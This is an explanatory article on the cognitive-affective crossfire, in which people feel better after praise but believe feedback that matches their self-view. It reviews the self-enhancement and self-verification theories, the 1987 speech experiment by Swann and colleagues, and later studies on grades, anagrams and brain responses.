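# Liking Praise and Believing Consistent Feedback: The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire

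## Two theories about how people take praise and criticism

The cognitive-affective crossfire is a conflict between how feedback makes a person feel and whether the person believes it. On average, people feel better after praise than after criticism, whatever they think of themselves. Whether they believe feedback depends more on their existing opinion of themselves, and they tend to find feedback that matches it accurate. People with a good opinion of themselves have little reason to notice the difference, because they find praise both pleasant and believable. People with a low opinion of themselves can find criticism both convincing and painful, or enjoy a compliment without believing it. Swann, Griffin and colleagues named this conflict in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (1987), which reports an experiment that measured both reactions in the same people. The distinction may matter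 for AI, because developers train and test models partly on people's ratings of responses, and a rating could reflect either reaction.

A hypothetical student, Dana, thinks she is socially awkward. Psychologists call this belief a self-view, which is what a person believes about themselves, either in general (self-esteem) or on one trait. After a party, one classmate tells Dana that she was charming, and another tells her that she came across as awkward. The compliment is favourable feedback because it is positive, whether or not she agrees with it. The criticism is self-consistent feedback because it matches her self-view.

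Self-enhancement theorists predict that the compliment will make Dana feel better and that she will be inclined to believe it, because she wants to think well of herself. The criticism should upset her, and she should look for a reason to discount it, such as the loud music or the classmate's bad mood. Self-consistency theorists predict nearly the reverse. Dana believes she has years of evidence that she is awkward. The criticism fits that evidence, so she should judge it accurate and her critic perceptive, and she may even take some comfort in finding that she knows herself. The compliment should leave her doubtful and a little uneasy.

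Both camps, at least to begin with, expected Dana's feelings and her beliefs to move together. They disagreed about the direction.

### The reasons behind the predictions

Self-enhancement is the more intuitive of the two motives. *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) traces the theory to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 described a vital human need to view oneself positively. Later researchers found many habits that seem to serve this need. People credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. They also predict better futures for themselves than for the average person and think they are less prone to bias than others.

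The theory also has a stronger version, which Swann and colleagues describe as its most popular and most logically consistent form. If everyone needs self-esteem, people who have little of it should want it most, much as a hungry person wants dinner more than someone who has just eaten. If this version is right, Dana should enjoy the compliment and mind the criticism more than a confident student would.

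The rival theory needs more defending because it implies that people hold on to opinions that make them unhappy. Its founder was Prescott Lecky, an American psychologist whose book *Self-Consistency* appeared in 1945, four years after his death. Velleman (2009), in *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy*, calls its thesis simple but startling. Lecky proposed to explain all of psychology by one principle, the effort to keep the personality unified. He thought people need to feel that their surroundings are stable and intelligible: "In a world which is incomprehensible, no one can feel secure." A person therefore builds an organised picture of the world around their conception of themselves, which is the most constant thing in their experience. On Lecky's account, anything that contradicts this conception threatens the whole picture, even if it is flattering.

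Dana's case helps explain this. Because she expects to be awkward, she knows which invitations to decline and how long to stay at the ones she accepts. If the compliment is right, she has been misreading people's faces for years and can no longer be sure what any of them meant. A stable self-view can be unflattering and still serve the two functions Kwang and Swann describe: guiding behaviour and supporting a person's sense that things are as they should be.

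Swann and colleagues describe a version of the theory in which the structure of people's thought also makes confirming information seem especially trustworthy and accurate. So Dana doesn't need to like bad news to doubt the compliment. She checks it against what she thinks she knows, as she would with any other claim, and finds that it doesn't match.

Almost forty years separate Lecky's book from the theory's modern form. Swann and Bosson explain the gap in *Self and Identity*. Psychologists of the 1960s took up the sociologist Erving Goffman's view of the self as a performance that changes with the audience. Researchers who studied "self-consistency" in those years typically left out lasting self-views. They coaxed participants into behaving in ways that made them look deficient, then watched them try to save face. These experiments couldn't show whether feedback matched a person's self-view,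 because the researchers hadn't measured it. Lasting self-views returned to mainstream social psychology during the 1970s, partly through evidence that people store representations of themselves in memory and use them to process new information.

William Swann then set out self-verification theory in 1983. Self-verification is the motive to have one's self-view confirmed. Swann's *Where Two Roads Meet* (1987) starts, as Lecky did, from the idea that people want to know what to expect from the world. It follows the sociologists Charles Horton Cooley and George Herbert Mead in holding that people form self-views by watching their own behaviour and other people's reactions to it. The more such evidence people collect, the more certain they become of their self-views. The theory concerns only self-views that people hold firmly.

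### Who can tell the theories apart

Suppose the classmate had paid the compliment to Omar, who thinks he is good company. Self-enhancement theorists expect him to welcome it because he likes to think well of himself. Self-verification theorists expect the same because it confirms what he believes. Welcoming the compliment would fit both theories, so testing more people like Omar wouldn't help decide between them. Dana's reaction would help because favourable feedback contradicts her view of herself.

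This is a problem in practice because people like Dana are harder to find. Swann and colleagues point out that most college students, the usual participants, have fairly high self-esteem. So when a study finds that unselected undergraduates prefer praise, the praise also matches how most of them already see themselves. Even splitting the sample at the median may put students with reasonably good opinions of themselves in the "low self-esteem" group.

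A proper test therefore needs four groups, with favourable and unfavourable feedback each given to some people with positive self-views and some with negative self-views. Suppose each person answers one question about the feedback on a scale from 1 to 9. The invented averages below show what each theory predicts in its purest form.

| Self-view | Self-enhancement only: favourable feedback | Self-enhancement only: unfavourable feedback | Self-verification only: favourable feedback | Self-verification only: unfavourable feedback |
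|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Negative | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The two theories differ only in the row for negative self-views. The row for positive self-views is the same under both, so Omar's case can't show which theory is right.

Two quantities summarise a table like this. The first, the favourability effect, is the difference between reactions to favourable and unfavourable feedback, averaged across self-views. In the self-enhancement case, the difference is 4 points in each row, so the effect is 4. In the self-verification case, it is 4 points in one row and minus 4 in the other, so the effect is zero.

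The consistency effect is how much the reaction depends on whether the feedback matches the self-view. A simple way to compute it is to average the two cells where they match (positive self-view with favourable feedback, negative with unfavourable) and subtract the average of the two where they don't. This gives 8 − 4 = 4 for the self-verification case and 6 − 6 = 0 for the self-enhancement case. Statistically, the favourability effect is a main effect of feedback, and the consistency effect is an interaction between feedback and self-view. Kwang and Swann use these two effects to score the rival theories.

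A study can find both effects at once. Suppose people with positive self-views rate praise 9 and criticism 3, while people with negative self-views rate them 6 and 4. The favourability effect is still 4, but there is now also a consistency effect of 2. People with negative self-views still prefer praise, but by a smaller margin. Kwang and Swann count this pattern as support for self-verification because the theory concerns whether feedback matches a person's self-view and does not require an outright preference for criticism. That reading is defensible, but the result is weaker than readers might expect when they hear that people with low self-esteem "prefer" negative feedback, so it helps to check which of the two a given study found.

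The strong version of self-enhancement theory predicts a negative consistency effect. If people with negative self-views crave praise more than others do, the gap between their responses to praise and criticism should be wider. For example, they might give praise a 9 and criticism a 3, while people with positive self-views give 7 and 5. The consistency effect would then be minus 2. A consistency effect of zero on some measure therefore counts against both the strong version and self-verification, but is compatible with the plain version.

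Two-by-two tables don't show how closely feedback matches a person's self-view. Praise can contradict a bad self-view, but it can also be more positive than a good one. Kwang and Swann cite a 1994 study of married couples in which people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses who judged them either negatively or extremely positively.

### Shrauger's proposal

By the mid-1970s researchers had been running such experiments for years, and some results favoured self-enhancement while others favoured self-consistency. In a 1975 review, the psychologist J. S. Shrauger suggested that both sets of results were sound and that the researchers had measured different things. Those who asked participants how pleased or disappointed they were with the feedback tended to find that everyone preferred praise. When researchers instead tested what participants remembered of the feedback, or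 asked how well it described them, the responses tended to depend on how participants saw themselves.

Shrauger proposed that affective reactions depend on how favourable feedback is, while cognitive reactions depend on how consistent it is with the recipient's self-view. An affective reaction is how feedback makes the recipient feel, which researchers usually measure with scales of mood or satisfaction. A cognitive reaction is what the recipient thinks of the feedback, such as whether it is accurate, what caused it and whether its source is competent. Swann and colleagues restrict "cognitive" to relatively analytical, controlled judgements, because even feeling hurt by a remark takes some cognition to understand it.

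If Shrauger was right, each theory is partly right about Dana. She feels better after the compliment, as self-enhancement theorists expect, but she believes the criticism, as self-consistency theorists expect. Whichever remark she hears, she is caught in a crossfire between what she likes and what she believes.

Some reactions, such as liking for the person who gave the feedback, don't fit neatly into either class. Dana might like the classmate who praised her more because the praise was pleasant, but also less because the classmate seems a poor judge of character. Swann and colleagues expected liking to mix the two kinds of reaction for roughly this reason.

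Stake (1982), in *Reactions to Positive and Negative Feedback*, went further and proposed replacing the two classes with a continuum. Mood and satisfaction would sit at the affective end, and changes in people's estimates of themselves at the cognitive end. Judgements of the source's accuracy and explanations of what caused the result would fall in the middle. This conflicts with the approach of Swann and colleagues, who use perceived accuracy as one of their main cognitive measures. If Stake is right, people's ratings of accuracy partly reflect how much they liked the feedback.

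Shrauger's idea fit the published results reasonably well, but other researchers were slow to accept it. Swann and colleagues give two reasons. One is that no study in his review had measured both feelings and judgements. He was comparing experiments on feelings with separate experiments on judgements, and these could have differed in other ways, such as how believable the feedback was or how low the "low self-esteem" group scored. Any such difference might have produced the contrast that he attributed to the difference in measures.

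It is easy to go wrong when measuring cognitive and affective reactions in one study. Swann and colleagues discuss a 1981 study in which McFarlin and Blascovich asked people how well they expected to do on a task (a cognitive measure) and how well they would prefer to do (meant as the affective measure). The preference measure correlated at 0.62 with one of the cognitive measures, almost as closely as the two cognitive measures correlated with each other (0.67). A preference about a future score is not a feeling about feedback one has just received, so the result is at best loosely relevant to Shrauger's view, even though it appears to count against it.

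Stake gave 236 undergraduates a set of tests, supposedly of their potential for college and career work, and reported scores 12 to 15 percentile points above or below each student's own estimate. The students then rated their satisfaction, their mood and the accuracy of the test on seven-point scales. Satisfaction averaged 5.58 after the higher scores and 3.92 after the lower ones, mood averaged 5.17 and 3.92, and self-esteem did not change either gap. The results show a favourability effect and no detectable consistency effect, which fits Shrauger's view.

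Students with high self-esteem rated the test's accuracy at 5.40 after good news and 4.04 after bad news. For students with low self-esteem, the ratings were 4.65 and 4.06, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Self-esteem was therefore related to judgements of accuracy but not to feelings. Even so, students with low self-esteem did not find the bad news more accurate than the good.

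Stake's design may account for some of this. Every student received a score well above or well below their own estimate, so the unfavorable scores contradicted that estimate as much as the favorable ones did. An unfavorable score could match only a student's broader sense of being a poor performer. A sharper test would tell people with clearly negative self-views something they already believed.

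The other reason for the slow reception was theoretical. Shrauger said little about why feelings and judgements should follow different rules, and both of the theories he was reconciling gave reason to think they should not. Swann and colleagues observe that each theory assumes a single system in the mind that resolves conflicts between thoughts, feelings and actions. Lecky had based his whole psychology on this unity. Such a system makes it hard to explain the person Shrauger described, who accepts a criticism as true and goes on feeling wretched about it, with neither reaction correcting the other. Swann and colleagues made the missing measurements first and turned to the explanation once they had results.

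## The 1987 speech experiment: mood and perceived accuracy measured together

Swann and colleagues tested Shrauger's proposal with an experiment built around a short speech.

At the start of a semester, the researchers gave a large group of psychology students the Texas Social Behavior Inventory, a questionnaire on social confidence. It includes statements such as "I have no doubts about my social competence", and scores can range from 16 to 80. The researchers then recruited 106 of these students, 48 men and 58 women. Those who had scored below 51, the 20th percentile, were classed as having negative self-views, and those who had scored above 66, the 80th percentile, as having positive ones. The experimenters who ran the sessions didn't know which students had positive self-views and which had negative ones.

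The experimenter told each student that the study was about first impressions based only on nonverbal behaviour. The student would read a speech aloud, and another participant would watch through a soundproof one-way mirror and then write down an impression. The speech consisted of unremarkable passages from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape*. After a five-minute wait, the experimenter gave the student a handwritten evaluation, supposedly by someone of the same sex.

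The researchers had in fact written it beforehand, in two versions. The favourable one said the student was socially self-confident, was probably "comfortable and at ease" around people he or she didn't know well, and had little doubt about his or her social competence. The unfavourable one said the student didn't seem very self-confident socially, probably felt somewhat uncomfortable and anxious around strangers, and seemed to have "some doubts" about his or her social competence.

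These sentences are close to the wording of the questionnaire, so the feedback matched or contradicted a belief that the researchers had measured. In Stake's study, by contrast, every score differed from the student's own estimate. The criticism was also mild, and no student read that they were boring or disliked. Students could easily dismiss the evaluation because its supposed author hadn't heard the speech. Judging by their comments afterwards, most students found the story plausible. The researchers dropped the data from five who were suspicious.

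### The questions

Immediately after reading the evaluation, the students answered questions about it and about their mood. Some answered the mood questions first and others second, so that the researchers could check whether the order mattered.

The accuracy score was the sum of students' answers to five questions, each on a nine-point scale, so it could range from 5 to 45. Two of the questions were "How accurate do you think this impression of you was?" and "How much did you agree with this impression of you?" The other three asked how well thought out the impression was, how much a stranger could learn from it, and how much the evaluator had learned by watching the speech.

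Students also answered questions about whether the evaluator was good at reading people and whether silent behaviour reveals much about personality. In two more questions, they rated how far the evaluator's impression came from their own behaviour during the speech and how far it came from the evaluator's personal way of judging others.

The researchers also measured liking for the evaluator, which they called attraction, with two questions. One asked how much the student would probably like the evaluator. The other was "Describe your general reaction to the person who wrote the impression of you", with answers from extremely negative to extremely positive. The second question doesn't specify a basis for the reaction, so a student's answer could reflect warmth, respect for the evaluator's judgement, or both.

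The students reported their mood on the Multiple Affect Adjective Checklist, a list of adjectives describing feelings. It gives separate scores for depression, anxiety and hostility, which the researchers also added together for an overall score.

### Accuracy, mood and liking

The table gives the averages for four of the measures and the two effects calculated from them. In the published mood table, a higher number means a better mood, even though the rows have labels such as "overall negative affect" and "depression".

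| Measure (possible range) | Positive self-view, favourable feedback | Positive self-view, unfavourable feedback | Negative self-view, favourable feedback | Negative self-view, unfavourable feedback | Favourability effect | Consistency effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the feedback (5–45) | 32.45 | 10.50 | 20.62 | 29.22 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Competence of the evaluator (4–36) | 26.29 | 12.11 | 18.19 | 22.47 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
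| Overall mood (0–89) | 67.09 | 55.05 | 59.85 | 51.97 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Liking for the evaluator (2–18) | 12.90 | 7.00 | 12.92 | 10.07 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

Students with positive self-views rated the favourable evaluation 21.95 points more accurate than the unfavourable one (32.45 versus 10.50), while students with negative self-views rated it 8.60 points less accurate (20.62 versus 29.22). The favourability effect is (21.95 − 8.60) / 2, or about 6.7 points. The consistency effect, which compares evaluations that matched students' self-views with those that did not, is (32.45 + 29.22) / 2 − (10.50 + 20.62) / 2, or about 15.3 points.

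Both groups felt better after praise, by 12.04 points for people with positive self-views and 7.88 for people with negative ones. The favourability effect on mood is therefore (12.04 + 7.88) / 2, about 10.0, and the consistency effect is (67.09 + 51.97) / 2 − (55.05 + 59.85) / 2, about 2.1. Because the mood and accuracy scales differ in length, the two effects are better compared within each measure. Consistency affected perceived accuracy more than twice as much as favourability did. It affected mood about a fifth as much, and the researchers could not distinguish that effect from chance.

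The crossfire appears among students with negative self-views who read the criticism. They rated it well above the middle of the accuracy scale, and their mood was the worst of the four groups. Stake's students with low self-esteem had shown no preference for favourable feedback, but here students with negative self-views found criticism significantly more accurate than praise and thought the evaluator who criticised more competent than the one who praised. Two other measures, how revealing silent behaviour is and how far their own behaviour had caused the impression, showed differences in the same direction, but these were not statistically reliable.

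Each student read only one evaluation, so these comparisons are between groups. The averages can't show whether the students who believed the criticism most also felt worst.

The mood results also count against the strong version of self-enhancement theory, which Swann and colleagues suggested giving up. The gap in mood between praise and criticism was, if anything, smaller among students with negative self-views.

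Praise improved students' mood and also led them to rate the feedback as more accurate. These two effects were about the same size relative to the ordinary variation between people, as shown by their F values, which grow as an effect becomes large compared with that variation. The F value for favourability was 17.85 on accuracy and 15.92 on mood. The two measures differed mainly in the effect of consistency, which was large for accuracy (F = 75.28) and undetectable for mood.

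Swann and colleagues report that consistency accounted for 88 per cent of the systematic variation in accuracy ratings and favourability for 5 per cent, a ratio of nearly eighteen to one. Their F values imply a ratio nearer four to one. Converted to correlations, they are about 0.67 for consistency and 0.41 for favourability, whereas Kwang and Swann list the experiment at 0.28 and 0.30 in their 2010 review.

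Liking for the evaluator showed both effects. Students liked an admiring evaluator almost equally, whatever they thought of themselves (12.90 and 12.92). Students with negative self-views disliked a critical evaluator less than other students did, but they still preferred the admiring one, even though they thought that evaluator was the poorer judge.

### Why the students believed what they did

Some of the consistency effect on accuracy comes from what the questions asked. A student who thinks she is socially anxious, and who then rates how much she agrees with a description of her as socially anxious, is largely reporting her self-view again. Ratings of the evaluator's competence showed the same pattern, and they are better evidence because a student could accept the criticism and still think the evaluator had made a lucky guess.

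Swann and colleagues point out that their two groups' self-views were not equally extreme. Students with positive self-views averaged 70 on the questionnaire, 22 points above its midpoint of 48. Students with negative self-views averaged 46, only 2 points below it. Their self-views were negative mostly by comparison with other students', so the criticism probably fitted them less closely than the praise fitted the confident group. This could explain why students rated praise as more accurate overall, even if they all judged accuracy only by consistency with their self-views.

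That may well be right, though the experiment can't separate it from a simple wish to believe good things. A rough calculation suggests that the midpoint of the questionnaire is a poor guide to a neutral self-view. If the gap between accuracy ratings for praise and criticism changes steadily with questionnaire score, a straight line through the two groups implies that a student scoring about 53 would find both evaluations equally accurate. The 20th percentile was 51, so not many more than the bottom fifth of students would find the criticism more accurate. This estimate rests on only two points, but it would help explain why Stake, who divided an unselected sample into low, medium and high groups, found no such reversal.

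Another possibility is that the students were right about how they had come across. Two observers watched the speeches and rated each student on traits such as shy or outgoing and awkward or poised. They rated students with positive self-views as more sociable and self-confident, averaging 95.9 against 85.1, and guessed better than chance which students had high self-esteem. So a confident student who rejected the unfavourable evaluation may have been correcting a mistake about how she had come across.

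The students with negative self-views looked somewhat less confident to observers than the others did, so their accuracy ratings may partly reflect how they actually came across, not just whether the feedback matched their self-views. This difference probably doesn't explain most of the effect. The correlation between students' self-views and the observers' ratings is only about 0.27, much weaker than the consistency effect on accuracy, and the students with negative self-views believed the criticism more readily than the difference in confidence would justify.

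### Two groups of measures, and a mood that faded

Swann and colleagues next checked whether the cognitive and affective measures captured different things. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that explain why some answers rise and fall together. Each measure has a loading on each dimension, which shows how closely the two are related. A loading near zero means they are almost unrelated.

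The measures fell along two dimensions, one cognitive and one for mood. Perceived accuracy (0.99), the evaluator's competence (0.94) and the other three cognitive measures loaded heavily on the first, while depression (0.93), anxiety (0.82) and hostility (0.74) loaded heavily on the second. All of these loaded hardly at all on the other dimension. Liking for the evaluator was the only measure tied to both, at 0.49 on the cognitive dimension and −0.34 on the mood dimension. The minus sign probably means that higher mood scores indicated worse moods in this analysis, since people presumably like an evaluator more when they feel better. The two dimensions correlated at only −0.24.

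The researchers took this as evidence that cognitive and affective reactions are relatively independent. They found it especially striking because both sets of measures relied on self-report, which should have made them more closely related. But the cognitive questions used nine-point scales and the mood scores came from an adjective checklist, and this difference in format would tend to weaken the relationship.

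The choice of participants matters more. Praise improved mood in both groups, but it raised accuracy ratings among students with positive self-views and lowered them among students with negative self-views. Mood and accuracy ratings should therefore correlate positively in the first group and negatively in the second. A sample that mixes the two groups will show a weak overall correlation because these patterns largely cancel. The weak correlation thus repeats much of what the averages already show, and it provides little evidence about whether separate mental systems produced the answers. In a sample made up only of confident people, accuracy ratings and mood might well rise together.

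The order of the questionnaires unexpectedly affected mood ratings. Students who reported their mood straight after reading the evaluation averaged 65.16 after praise and 50.48 after criticism, a gap of 14.7 points. Among those who answered the cognitive questions first, the averages were 61.86 and 56.85, a gap of 5.0. In this second group, praise had a reliable advantage on only one affective measure, liking for the evaluator. Accuracy and the other cognitive ratings were the same in either order.

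The 10-point effect on mood is an average over two rather different situations. Feelings may have faded because a few minutes had passed, or working through analytical questions may have dampened them. A group of students who spent the same minutes on an unrelated task could have separated the two explanations, but the experiment had none. Swann and colleagues did rule out the idea that the questions made students notice a clash between what they felt and what they believed, since feelings also faded among students with positive self-views, who had no such clash.

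### A fast reaction and a slower check

To supply the explanation missing from Shrauger's review, Swann and colleagues proposed that people have two partly independent systems, one affective and one cognitive. The affective system responds quickly to possible danger. It makes only crude distinctions, such as threatening or not threatening, and does little to check whether the information is true. The slower cognitive system classifies the feedback, searches memory for what the person knows about themselves, and accepts the feedback if the two agree. Whether the feedback is good or bad affects acceptance only by determining whether it matches that self-knowledge.

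When a classmate calls Dana awkward, she feels hurt before she has considered whether the remark is fair. A moment later she remembers other parties and decides that it is. Agreeing with the remark doesn't remove the hurt, because whether a remark is pleasant and whether it is accurate are separate questions.

The researchers thought the slower system could have some influence over the faster one. They described a flight attendant who turns anger at a drunk passenger into sympathy by supposing that he is grieving for his wife. They also took the order effect as a sign that considered judgements gain influence as feelings fade. They thought this could harm people with negative self-views. Someone who comes to value criticism for being trustworthy may choose friends and partners who supply more of it, and become more depressed as a result.

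The order effect only weakly supports this account, though. Mood differences faded while judgements lasted, but the theory also concerns how quickly each reaction starts. The researchers did not time either reaction, and a feeling that fades quickly may have started slowly.

Swann later revised the account from two systems to a sequence. In *The Search for Beauty and Truth*, Swann and Schroeder (1995) proposed that people begin with an almost automatic attraction to favourable evaluations. With enough motivation and mental capacity, they then compare the evaluation with how they see themselves, and sometimes with who they want to be or think they ought to be. With still more capacity, they weigh costs and benefits. In *The Saboteur Within*, Ashokkumar and Swann (2020) give a simpler explanation for the order. They say that checking whether an evaluation fits takes an extra step because a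 person must first recognise that it is positive.

The sequence is simpler because it needs no special system for detecting threats. But if the check simply replaced the first reaction, the mood of students with negative self-views should have reversed once they had thought the evaluation over. The published averages show no such reversal. Across both groups of students, mood was still somewhat better after praise when the cognitive questions came first, although the difference was no longer reliable.

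Recordings of brain activity measure timing more directly. Helming, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of depressive symptoms on neuronal processing of social evaluative feedback*, asked 62 adults to rate themselves on 180 adjectives. A week later, the participants read ratings of themselves, supposedly from two experts and two peers, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third of the ratings matched their own, and the rest were one to three points better or worse. The participants guessed each rating before seeing it.

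An early brain response, between 166 and 326 milliseconds after the rating appeared, did not reliably depend on whether the rating matched the person's self-view. A later response, between 450 and 850 milliseconds, was stronger when the rating did not match. This fits the idea that comparing feedback with the self-view takes time. The early response is harder to reconcile with a fast threat detector, because it grew whenever a rating differed from the person's guess, whether the rating was better or worse. Checking a rating against a guess also involves comparing it with something in memory, and this evidently happened within a third of a second. Neither response directly measures feeling, so the study supports the theory's account of the slower process better than its account of the faster one.

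The general assumption that feeling comes first is also doubtful. Lai, Hagoort and Casasanto (2012), in *Affective Primacy vs. Cognitive Primacy*, studied how people process pictures and words. A person who sees a snake may register both that it is dangerous and that it is an animal, and they found that which kind of information is available sooner depends on the context. Recognising an animal is a different task from judging a remark about oneself, but the result makes it risky to assume that feeling always comes first.

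### Does consistency affect mood at all?

The claim that consistency does not affect mood rests on the failure to find an effect, and the experiment could easily have missed a small one. Dividing the 10-point favourability effect by the square root of its F value, 15.92, gives a rough standard error of 2.5 points. The consistency effect comes from the same four averages, so its standard error should be similar. The data are therefore compatible with a consistency effect on mood of about −3 to +7 points, and the upper end is most of the size of the favourability effect.

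Swann and colleagues may also have missed some effects on mood, because they relied on students' own reports and scored them only for depression, anxiety and hostility, with no separate score for pleasant feelings. If criticism reassured the students who agreed with it, as Lecky's theory suggests, this would most likely show on the anxiety scale. But criticism made students with negative self-views 2.75 points more anxious than praise did, almost the same as the gap among confident students (2.62). Criticism lowered the hostility scores (lower means more hostile) of confident students by 4.22 points and those of the others by only 0.98, but this difference between the groups was not statistically reliable.

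Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?*, treats the missing effect as a serious problem for self-verification theory. If people want their self-views confirmed, he argues, confirmation should bring some satisfaction. Criticism should therefore hurt less when it agrees with a negative self-view, because it frustrates one desire while satisfying another. Gregg thinks people with low self-esteem would much rather the criticism were false, but they believe it because anyone who sincerely holds a belief has to regard statements that agree with it as more likely to be true. *Says Who?* makes the related argument that people prefer self-consistent feedback because they find it more accurate.

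Gregg tested this by asking 179 people, mostly female students, to imagine hearing flattering and critical statements about themselves. People with lower self-esteem found the criticism more plausible than others did, but they expected it to upset them just as much, and they wanted it to be true slightly less than others did. In a second study, with 141 high school students and their parents, participants generally wanted a flattering impression to be true and a critical one to be false, whatever their view of themselves. The feedback in both studies was imaginary, and people may be poor at predicting a subtle feeling of reassurance.

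Gregg's reading of the accuracy ratings is at least as good as one based on a motive. The slower system that Swann and colleagues describe compares feedback with memory, and a person can do this without wanting any particular answer. Gregg's argument from mood is weaker, because it treats an uncertain result as if it showed there was no effect.

A later study with a more sensitive design did find that consistency affects mood. In *Adolescents’ affective and neural responses to parental praise and criticism* (2022), van Houtum, Will and colleagues showed 59 adolescents 45 words, ranging from "sweet" to "unreliable", that a parent had supposedly chosen to describe them. The adolescents rated their mood after each word. Most of them had rated how well each word applied to them weeks earlier. Negative words worsened their mood, and did so more when they thought the word didn't describe them.

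Criticism from a parent may work differently from a stranger's note about a speech, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign which words an adolescent would think described them. However, each participant gave dozens of mood ratings, while the students in 1987 completed only one checklist. The adolescents still disliked criticism they thought was fair, as Shrauger's proposal predicts, but agreeing with it seems to have made it less upsetting.

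## Repeating the test with exam grades, anagram scores and self-esteem beliefs

Students in the speech experiment received a stranger's opinion of their social manner after a few silent minutes. Most feedback people care about is harder to dismiss. Other researchers looked for the same split between feelings and beliefs using exam grades, puzzle scores and intelligence tests. Their results were much more consistent for feelings than for beliefs.

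Swann and colleagues counted two earlier published attempts to test Shrauger's proposal directly, but did not include Stake's experiment. In one of the two, a 1981 study, McFarlin and Blascovich asked about preferred future scores instead of feelings about a result.

The close link between preferences and expectations is less of a problem for Shrauger than it seems. A person who expects to solve 8 puzzles out of 20 may say she would prefer to solve 12, while someone who expects to solve 15 may say 18. Their stated preferences differ because their expectations differ, even if a perfect score would delight them both. So answers to a question about preference can reflect what people expect as well as what they want.

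Kwang and Swann also point out that the researchers measured people's views of their social skill but then tested them on a spatial task. Even so, the 64 participants treated feedback as a better guide to future success when it was consistent with their self-views, whether or not it was favourable. Kwang and Swann give correlations of 0.41 for consistency and 0.00 for favourability, where 0 means no effect and psychologists usually call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The part of the experiment that did measure a cognitive reaction therefore agrees with Shrauger.

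### Midterm grades and the median split

Moreland and Sweeney's 1984 study is a more serious challenge. They related students' scores on a real midterm exam to their feelings afterwards and their opinions of the exam. Swann and colleagues call the findings complex but accept that both kinds of reaction supported self-enhancement. Even students with low self-esteem generally thought good results described them better than bad ones.

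For the 166 students, Kwang and Swann report favourability effects of 0.57 on mood, 0.69 on satisfaction, 0.39 on students' explanations of their result and 0.22 on perceived accuracy. All four consistency effects were between −0.03 and −0.09. Students felt better about good grades and found them more believable, and their self-esteem made almost no difference to either reaction.

Swann and colleagues replied that Moreland and Sweeney had put the wrong people in the low-self-esteem group. A median split can place students with fairly good opinions of themselves in that group, and these students would reject a bad grade because it contradicts those opinions. Their reaction would look like self-enhancement but would be a consistency effect.

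The premise of this reply is sound. *The Self*, a textbook chapter, cites Heine and Lehman's 1999 analysis of many Western samples, in which fewer than 7 per cent of participants scored below the midpoint of a self-esteem scale. In a sample like that, at least six out of seven people in the "low" half would have scored at the midpoint or above.

But the reply explains only part of the result. For a consistency effect, the preference for good news only has to be weaker in people with lower self-esteem, and a median split should make that pattern harder to detect without removing it.

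The speech experiment can be used to estimate roughly how much a median split would blur the results. Its cut-off scores of 51 and 66, the 20th and 80th percentiles, suggest that the full group of students averaged about 58.5 on the questionnaire. If scores followed a normal curve, the lower half would average about 51.4 and the upper half about 65.6. On the same straight-line assumption that put the break-even score near 53, the lower half would rate criticism about 2 points more accurate than praise, and the upper half would rate praise about 16 points more accurate than criticism. The consistency effect would shrink from 15.3 points to about 9. So a median split could easily hide a preference for criticism among students with low self-esteem, but it should have left a visible difference between the two halves, and Moreland and Sweeney found none.

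Other features of the study may account for the rest. General self-esteem is a poor guide to how well a student expects to do in one course. Someone who feels awkward at parties may be quite sure of getting an A in statistics, so an A would be consistent with her view of herself. Kwang and Swann argue that researchers should measure the self-view that the feedback is about, such as people's opinions of their social skill when the feedback concerns social skill.

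They also object to the statistics, so they left the study out of their final pooled estimates. Moreland and Sweeney controlled for students' performance expectations before testing for an effect of self-esteem. A student with a low opinion of her ability expects a C, and that expectation probably makes the C seem right when she gets it. Controlling for the expectation therefore leaves little for her self-view to explain.

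This is a good objection, and expectations did influence the students' responses. *The Effects of Self-Esteem and Expectancies for Success on Affective Reactions* (1992) supports the general point. Among 132 university students, explanations of an academic result were related to whether it had confirmed their expectations. But the objection also creates a problem for self-verification theory. If self-views affect belief only by changing what people expect, the effect may just be the ordinary doubt people feel about any surprising result.

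Students can also have good reasons to think a real exam was accurate or inaccurate, such as having revised hard and done well, or having misread a question. Because the grades weren't assigned at random, some of the effect of favourability on perceived accuracy may come from these differences rather than from wishful thinking.

### Anagrams, and a third concern

Jussim, Yen and Aiello (1995), in *Self-Consistency, Self-Enhancement, and Accuracy in Reactions to Feedback*, separated two questions that the other studies had treated as one: whether feedback is consistent with what a person already thinks, and whether it is good evidence about what the person can do. A poor score on a word puzzle is some evidence of poor puzzle-solving, whether or not it fits the solver's self-view. Someone who wants an accurate opinion of herself should take the score into account even when it surprises her.

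The researchers gave 172 people either positive or negative feedback on an anagram test. People's feelings depended on how favourable the feedback was, and they felt better when it was positive. Their judgements of its accuracy and their explanations of the result (attributions) depended on whether it matched their self-esteem. Participants with high self-esteem thought positive feedback more accurate and took more responsibility for it, while those with low self-esteem did the same with negative feedback. The speech experiment found this reversal too, but Stake's did not.

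Stake's students had shown a weaker version of the pattern in their explanations. After a bad score, students with high self-esteem blamed chance (3.79 on a seven-point scale) much more than ability (2.86). Students with low self-esteem blamed chance (3.65) and ability (3.87) about equally.

Unlike the other measures, people's evaluations of themselves and their expectations for future performance depended on both the feedback and their self-esteem. Participants thought better of themselves after positive feedback, and those with high self-esteem thought better of themselves than those with low self-esteem, whatever the feedback. Jussim and colleagues interpreted this as a mixture of accuracy and consistency, in which people revised their opinions of themselves in light of the evidence but started with different opinions.

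On a mood scale, however, researchers interpret an average difference between responses to good and bad feedback as self-enhancement, while here they interpret it as a concern for accuracy. This difference alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right, because someone who merely enjoyed thinking well of herself would also raise her opinion of herself after good news. Responses to bad news are more informative, because a self-enhancing person should lower her estimate by less than she would have raised it after equally good news.

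Stake's data allow that comparison, because her students estimated their own potential before and after receiving scores 12 to 15 percentile points above or below their first estimate. They raised their estimates by 8.3 points after good scores and lowered them by 7.4 after bad ones, ending up roughly halfway between their first estimate and the score. Yet they were far happier with the good scores. People protecting their opinion of themselves would probably have moved less after bad scores, so the similar shifts support the accuracy reading.

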